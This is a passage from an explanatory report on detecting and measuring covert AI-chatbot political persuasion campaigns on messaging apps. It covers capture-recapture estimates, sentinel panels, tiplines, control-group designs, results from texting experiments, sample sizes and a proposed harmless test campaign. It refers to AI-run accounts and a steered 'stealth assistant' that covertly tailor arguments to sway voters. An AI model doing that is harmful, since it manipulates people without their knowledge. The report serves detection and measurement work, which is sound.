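The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an account on one is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption is doubtful when some accounts are more conspicuous than others. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) scored coordinated Twitter accounts on how automated they looked. The coordinated accounts were more likely than others to score high, but in two of three cases most of them looked human.

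Suppose that 100 of the example campaign's accounts are clumsy and the other 400 are discreet.

| Accounts | True number | Found through tips | Found by the provider | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 100 | 30 | 80 | 24 |
| Discreet | 400 | 10 | 120 | 3 |
| All | 500 | 40 | 200 | 27 |

The two lists are as long as before, but the overlap is now 27, so the estimate drops to 40 × 200 ÷ 27, or about 296. When both methods are more likely to catch clumsy accounts, the estimate understates the campaign's size.

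Within each row the formula still gives the right answer (30 × 80 ÷ 24 = 100, and 10 × 120 ÷ 3 = 400). Investigators can therefore reduce the error by grouping accounts by a visible trait, such as messages per day, and estimating each group separately. This makes the estimates more uncertain, because an overlap of three could easily have been one or six.

The same problem arises in counting messages. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the 2019 Indian tipline, found that the more often public groups shared an image, the more likely it was to reach the tipline. Of the 257 clusters of text tips that contained a checkable claim, 93 percent matched something in the public groups. Estimating the number of rumours on WhatsApp from that overlap would give too low a figure, because a rumour that few people share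 is unlikely to appear in either source.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the provider bans accounts as soon as it finds them, fewer of them stay active long enough to prompt tips, so the overlap shrinks.

A random sentinel panel is better than tips for comparison with the provider's list, because it records a stranger's message whether or not the panellist finds it suspicious. The 20 contacts expected in a panel of 2,000 would come from about 20 different accounts. If the provider had found eight of those accounts, the estimate would again be 20 × 200 ÷ 8 = 500. Accounts that write to more people would still be more likely to appear on both lists.

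Comparing lists cannot count accounts that neither method can find. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) estimated that 9 percent of Twitter accounts were bots when its detector was trained only on older, simpler bots, and up to 15 percent when it was trained on a newer sample.

### From accounts to people

In the example, the provider can count 20,000 people who were contacted by the 200 accounts it identified. Scaling up to all 500 accounts gives 50,000, if the 300 accounts it missed wrote to as many people on average. If those 300 had written to only 50 people each, the true number would be 35,000.

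The panel provides a separate check. Twenty contacts among 2,000 random users imply that the campaign reached about 50,000 people, with an interval of roughly 31,000 to 77,000. The mistaken estimate of 296 accounts would imply 29,600 people, just below that interval. Such a disagreement is a reason to suspect that the two lists of accounts were not independent.

### Using a lead to search the panel

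Investigators can also use findings from one source to search another. For example, the 20 campaign messages in the panel's data may be hard to recognize without a lead from another source.

The lead might be a sender's number, a link or an argument. A single sender's number is of little use, because each account writes to only 100 of the app's 5 million users and the chance that a panel of 2,000 includes any of them is about 4 percent. Together, the tips and the metadata review identify 224 accounts, which would have written to about nine panellists. Investigators might notice that those nine messages all end by mentioning the same ballot measure, and then search for the measure in the rest of the panel's data, which contains 11 more messages about it.

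An AI developer that finds the customer behind the campaign can give investigators a better lead by supplying the wording of each opening message from its records. Investigators could then look for all 20 messages at once.

Searching for an argument will also find people who sincerely hold it. Investigators can run the same search on earlier months to estimate how many to expect.

Tips can arrive early enough for this to work. For images that appeared both on the Indian tipline and in public groups, Kazemi and colleagues found that 38.9 percent of shares in the groups came after the first tip. But that figure is for copies of the same image, not tailored messages.

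### Why contacted and uncontacted people differ

Knowing whom a campaign contacted isn't enough to measure its effect. Comparing those people with everyone else can be misleading because the campaign didn't choose them at random, so the two groups may have differed beforehand.

Suppose the example campaign writes to 50,000 undecided voters, 45 percent of whom would have ended up supporting its side anyway, compared with 55 percent of other users. The campaign wins over 100 of the people it contacts, which raises support among them to 45.2 percent. Comparing them with other users would suggest that the campaign had reduced support for its side by 9.8 points.

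Comparing people who replied with people who didn't is no better. Someone who already likes a candidate may be happier to chat about her.

Surveying the same people before and after contact removes fixed differences between them, but not changes that would have happened without the contact. Joe Bachman, a cofounder of Defend Our Courts, told Wisconsin Public Radio that most residents were unsure how to vote less than two months before the election. Many of them would have picked a candidate by election day without a chatbot, but an estimate based on before-and-after surveys would have included their decisions in the chatbot's effect.

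### Three fairer comparisons

In a **random holdout**, a cooperating campaign picks some people on its list at random and doesn't contact them, so that they can serve as the control group. VoteAmerica, a group that encourages voter turnout, did this in 2020 in a texting programme that contacted 11.9 million people.

Some open campaigns might cooperate with measurement, though covert operators won't. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News before the election that his team was using AI chatbots to text voters. The companies that sell the service could go further by not texting a small random share of every client's list, as a comparison group, and publishing one pooled result. The texting company Convos told Javaid in July that it was already about halfway to its goal of 100 campaigns this year. Pooling would also suit clients who prefer not to be named.

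**Chance variation in delivery.** Suppose a provider bans the example campaign after it has messaged half of its 50,000 targets, and the AI developer's records contain the full list. The 25,000 people it never reached are a fair comparison group if the software was working through the list in random order, but not if it started with the most promising voters. People whose messages failed to deliver are a worse comparison group, because those with outdated phone numbers have often moved house and may be less likely to vote for that reason.

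In a panel survey with a comparison group, researchers match panellists whom the campaign contacted with others who had given the same answers beforehand, then compare how much each group changes. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed equally, which is false if the campaign was good at finding people who were already about to adopt its view. The contacted group is also tiny. With 20 contacted panellists out of 2,000, researchers could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect of the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

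### What texting experiments have found

Most field experiments on political texting measure turnout, because American voter files record whether a person voted but not for whom. Researchers can therefore check turnout for millions of people without surveying them.

The largest published study of political text messages covered about 7.1 million people in the 2018 midterms. The messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). Messages that only urged people to vote early led them to vote sooner but didn't increase the total number of voters, so a count of early ballots alone would have made those messages look effective.

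VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* appears to summarize trials from the same 2018 programme, so its average of 0.26 points is not independent confirmation. It does show how much failed delivery can dilute an effect. The average rises to 0.42 points after excluding attempts to promote only early voting and people whose phone numbers were doubtful matches.

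Other results are in the same range or somewhat higher. In California's 2021 recall election, VoteAmerica found that people who were sent at least one text were 0.40 percentage points more likely to vote. *Who is mobilized to vote by short text messages?* (Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues, 2023) found a gain of 0.9 points among Finns aged 18 to 29.

These were reminders, and reminding a supporter to vote is easier than changing an opponent's mind. The closest test of vote choice is from Uganda, where Jablonski, Buntaine and colleagues texted people information about public services suited to their own circumstances. The messages didn't change how people voted (*Individualized Text Messages about Public Services Fail to Sway Voters*). According to AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, a 2024 campaign in Texas to build trust in elections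 raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections among conservative voters, although survey experiments with similar messages had found large effects.

There is less evidence on AI agents in real elections. Ash, Galletta and Opocher surveyed people three times around the November 2024 vote and found no clear effect of an AI chatbot on whether they said they had voted or which way. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomized experiment planned for Brazil's October elections, in which an AI talks on WhatsApp with people who distrust electoral institutions. This experiment is much closer to the example campaign in medium and method, but its participants have agreed to take part and it aims to encourage reflection.

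### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects require very large groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, with the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers need this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

For the stealth assistant's effect of 0.034, that is about 13,600 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

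Researchers need fewer participants if they already know what those participants thought, because earlier answers predict much of the variation in later ones. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's attitude to basic income, along with a few other traits. With 2,566 respondents, the standard error was 0.018, compared with the roughly 0.04 it would have been without adjustment. This reduces the required sample to about a fifth, or 2,800 per group. Their groups were smaller, so a two-sided test would have detected a true effect of 0.034 only about half the time.

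An experiment on a campaign that texts strangers needs far more people. If 2 percent of those contacted have a conversation, and the conversation moves each of them by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open conversation did, the average effect on everyone contacted is 0.0072 standard deviations.

| Groups compared | Difference | People per group | With earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a steered assistant and of an ordinary one | 0.034 | 13,600 | About 2,800 |
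| Everyone the example campaign contacts and a holdout | 0.0072 | About 300,000 | About 62,000 |
| People who reply and get persuasion, or reply and get a neutral chat | 0.36 | 121 | Fewer |

The example campaign contacts only 50,000 people. Even if it randomly held out another 50,000 and everyone in both groups answered surveys before and after, the experiment would be too small.

In the design in the last row, the campaign sends everyone the same neutral opening message. When someone replies, the software randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation or a chat about something else. The comparison includes only people who reply, so the 98 percent who never do don't dilute the result. This design measures the effect of the conversation but not of a persuasive opening message, and it requires an operator willing to forgo persuasion in half its conversations.

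All these figures count people who answer the final survey. If people irritated by the campaign ignored the survey, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem, with response rates that differed by less than half a percentage point between groups, but they paid $10 per survey.

### A test campaign of known size

Measuring the accuracy of these methods requires knowing the right answer. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) tested its detector on campaigns that Twitter had exposed, and had to assume that Twitter had found every account. If Twitter had missed some, they would count as false positives when the detector found them.

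Researchers could avoid that by running a harmless campaign themselves. They might recruit 10,000 users who agree to let unidentified accounts write to them about a harmless subject in the next six months, without being told which subject or when. Fifty AI-run accounts would then write to 5,000 of these users, chosen at random, with 100 assigned to each account. The accounts would try to interest people in growing wildflowers, tailoring their arguments to whether each person has a balcony, a garden or a windowsill. At the example's rate, 100 people would hold a sustained conversation. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the test and offer all 10,000 users a free packet of seeds.

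The teams running each method shouldn't know the campaign's subject or dates. The provider's management would have to approve the accounts without telling its detection staff.

| Method | What the test gives it | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| Tipline | 5,000 recipients | About five tips if 0.1 percent report; any accounts they share; no estimate of reach |
| Data donation | A request to all 10,000 volunteers | That half the donors were contacted |
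| Sentinel panel | 2,000 volunteers, 20 of them contacted | A contact rate of 1 percent and the date of the first message |
| Planted accounts | 50 fictional people added to the contact list | 50 contacts, and arguments that vary with the profile |
| Platform metadata | 50 accounts among 5 million | Those accounts, their 5,000 recipients and every innocent account flagged |
| AI developer's records | The test's use of its model | One customer with 50 personas and 100 sustained conversations |
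| Random holdout | Seed orders from both halves | No effect larger than about two percentage points |

Wrong estimates would also be useful, because researchers could use the errors to correct later ones. If only 40 percent of donors had been contacted, for example, researchers would learn that contacted people donate about two-thirds as often as others. They could also test capture-recapture directly. If the panel identified 17 accounts, the provider 30, and ten were on both lists, the estimate would be 51, close to the true 50. An estimate of 30 would show how strongly the methods favour the same accounts.

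The last row tests whether a team avoids overstating an effect. If a tenth of people would order seeds anyway, comparing two groups of 5,000 people can reliably detect only differences of about 1.7 percentage points or more. The 100 conversations could hardly move the average by more than half a point, so a team that reported a large effect would be wrong.

A second period with no test campaign would show how often each method raises a false alarm. In either period, the tipline would probably look better than it is, because people who have agreed to hear from unidentified accounts are more alert than most.

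### What each method can measure

The table covers the five quantities for a campaign like the one in the example. "Leads" means evidence that may help identify the operator but is seldom conclusive.

| Method | Existence | Exposure | Tailoring | Effect | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipline | Yes, if tips can be linked | No | Rarely | No | Leads |
| Data donation | Yes, with enough donors | Yes, if contacted people donate as often as others | Yes, in opening messages | No | Leads |
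| Sentinel panel | Yes, unless the campaign is small | Yes | Yes, with enough contacts | Only if very large | Leads |
| Planted accounts | Yes, if the campaign picks them | No | Yes, by varying profiles | No | Leads |
| Repeated test prompts | Yes, for an assistant steered for most users | No | Only with realistic user histories | No | The company, but not who gave the order |
| Platform metadata | Probable coordination | Contacts, but not what they read | No | Only on actions within the app | Leads |
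| AI developer's records | Yes, if it hosts the model | People who replied | Yes | No | Often |
| Two matched lists of accounts | Yes | Estimate, if the lists are independent | No | No | No |
| Random holdout | Already known | Yes, from the campaign's own list | Yes, if it shares messages | Yes, if large enough | Already known |
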